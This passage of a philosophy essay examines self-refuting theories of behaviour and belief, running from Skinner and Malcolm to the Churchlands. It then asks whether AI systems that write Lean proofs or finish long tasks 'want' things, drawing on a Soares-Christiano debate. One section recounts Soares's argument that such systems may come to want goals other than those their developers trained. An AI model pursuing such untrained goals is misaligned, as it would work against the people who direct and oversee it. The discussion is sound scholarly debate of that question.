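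Whitehead's remark works as an argument against behaviourism if no stimulus at the table accounts for it and if behaviourists can appeal only to present stimuli. Skinner denied the second premise. He thought most behaviour depends on its past consequences, as when a rat presses a lever more often because food has followed, and that we would need to know Whitehead's history to explain what he said. At the end of his book, he nevertheless guessed that the black scorpion was a metaphor for behaviourism.

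The guess is entertaining, but it illustrates a problem that Noam Chomsky raised in his 1959 review of the book. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or that it is hanging too low, or that it clashes with the wallpaper. A behaviourist can always find something about the painting to count as the stimulus, but only after hearing what the person says. This is a serious objection to Skinner's explanations of speech, and it doesn't depend on anyone having spoken about behaviourism.

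Skinner applied his theory to himself. In a 1971 lecture he compared a poet to a mother, who has a baby without designing it, and finished by saying that he had "had" his lecture in the same way. He added that with different genes and a different life he would have had a different lecture. His account is consistent and explains in outline why he wrote what he did, but it would not have let anyone predict a sentence of the lecture.

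### Theories that nobody could assert

A theory that fails to predict its own authors may only be incomplete. Seismology does not predict that there will be seismologists, but this does not make its account of earthquakes wrong. A theory does refute itself if it would have to be false for anyone to state it. For example, the claim "No English sentence has more than five words" is itself an English sentence with eight words.

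A stimulus-response theory of all behaviour must cover the writing of the book in which it appears. If it can't, the book is a counterexample, but a cathedral or a crossword is just as good a one. The book's only advantage as an example is that the theory's author can't deny that somebody wrote it.

Norman Malcolm tried to show something stronger in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). By "mechanism" he meant the view that the physical workings of the nervous system are enough to explain every movement a person makes. His argument was roughly this:

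1. If mechanism is true, the state of a person's nervous system fully explains each of her movements.
2. If it does, her desires and intentions don't explain any of them, so she never does anything for a reason.
3. To assert something is to do something with an intention.
4. Therefore, if mechanism is true, nobody ever asserts that it is.

Malcolm recognised that his argument does not show mechanism to be false. He held that we can conceive of a universe in which mechanism is true, but not of ourselves asserting it there. This conclusion does not depend on a failure of prediction, since it would hold even if a neuroscientist could predict every sound Malcolm made.

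Alvin Goldman challenged the second premise a year later, arguing that if a law links a desire to a brain state, both can explain the same movement. One of Malcolm's examples was a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. We can explain his movements by his nerves and muscles, or by his wanting the hat. If the hat had blown into the garden, he would have stayed on the ground, and the state of his nervous system would have been different too. The two explanations seem compatible, and if they are, a mechanist can still assert mechanism.

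Lynne Rudder Baker's target was a theory that actually denies that people have beliefs and desires. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that our ordinary talk of beliefs belongs to a mistaken theory of the mind, which neuroscience will probably replace. In *Saving Belief* (1987), Baker called this cognitive suicide. If there are no beliefs, nobody believes the Churchlands' view, let alone justifiably. It is also hard to see what would make their books contain claims rather than just rows of marks.

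Paul Churchland had already answered this kind of argument with a parody. A vitalist thinks that living things contain a vital spirit. When someone denies this, the vitalist replies that if the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit and would be dead, so we can ignore the denial. The vitalist has assumed that life requires a vital spirit, and Churchland says his critics similarly assume that making a claim requires beliefs.

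The parody shows that there is no outright contradiction. But biologists who reject vital spirit can explain what it is to be alive, whereas the Churchlands could only hope that someone would eventually explain what it is to make a claim without believing anything. Baker is right that they owe us this explanation, and until we have it, we have little reason to deny that beliefs exist.

Neither argument applies to a control theorist who accepts that people have desires and tries to explain how desires work, or to Steiner, who accepted everyday wants and denied only that there is a single correct account of them.

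### Machines that write research

The commenter's argument also assumes that only something with desires would write theory. AI systems can already write mathematical proofs, some of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

If such a system proves something that nobody had proved before, it has added to theory, but the proof is little evidence that the system has a desire. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not why it was written. A model might produce the proof in one pass, much as it might continue any other text. It might instead try a proof, find that Lean rejects a step, look for another route to the theorem, and arrive at the same proof. In the second case, something in the system represents the theorem as the thing to prove and keeps the system working towards a proof. The system therefore has a desire while it works, in the broad sense that requires no felt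 urge.

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that success at long tasks is closely connected with wanting things. A system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of whether it has feelings. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

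Soares's examples of long tasks included large engineering projects and a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Such tasks keep going wrong in ways nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target after each setback would never finish, so Soares thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI systems to get good at long tasks without developing more wants. He added that they need not want what their developers trained them to want. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but people invented birth control and ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of their friends.

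Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He pointed out that a writer can produce foreshadowing by deciding what will happen, making a note of it, and hinting at it in earlier chapters. None of these steps seems to require pursuing anything stubbornly. More generally, a system that is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" need not want X. If you ask it about Y, it will help you get Y just as readily.

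Other participants extended this point to tasks that last for months. A person could rate an AI's work every hour by how much it seemed to help a six-month project. The AI might then aim only at a good rating for the next hour, just as an employee can do useful work without caring about the company's plans. Someone replied that a company depends on what its employees and their bosses want. But those wants could all be short-term, except for those of whoever chose the project.

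One participant gave a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI systems would write novels that judges liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, he was 85 per cent confident that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", which was what they were arguing about. The first suggested asking a sample of researchers how much a given system seemed to want things.

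The disagreement is partly about the word "want". By Soares's definition, a language model that works around obstacles to finish whatever task it is given already wants to finish it, and some of his defenders said so. Christiano accepted that such models exist but thought that arguments about dangerous AI rely on a different sort of wanting, because you can change what these models want by changing the prompt. His distinction seems right, and it also applies to systems that do theoretical work. A system that will prove a conjecture or look for a counterexample, depending on what someone asks for, has a goal while it works. This doesn't show that it cares which answer is true, or that it would have taken up the question by itself.

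The commenter's premise was that people without agency would not *spontaneously* write about control theory. Machine-written research does not refute this, because people choose many of the problems and the models have learned from the work of people who wanted to solve similar ones. A participant in the discussion of long tasks mentioned a test that would come closer. Developers would remove every mention of some deep insight from a model's training data and see whether the model could arrive at it anyway. For example, they could remove everything about feedback but keep the telephone engineers' complaints about their amplifiers. If the model came up with control theory, it would matter whether somebody had asked it to fix the amplifiers or it had kept returning to the problem unasked.
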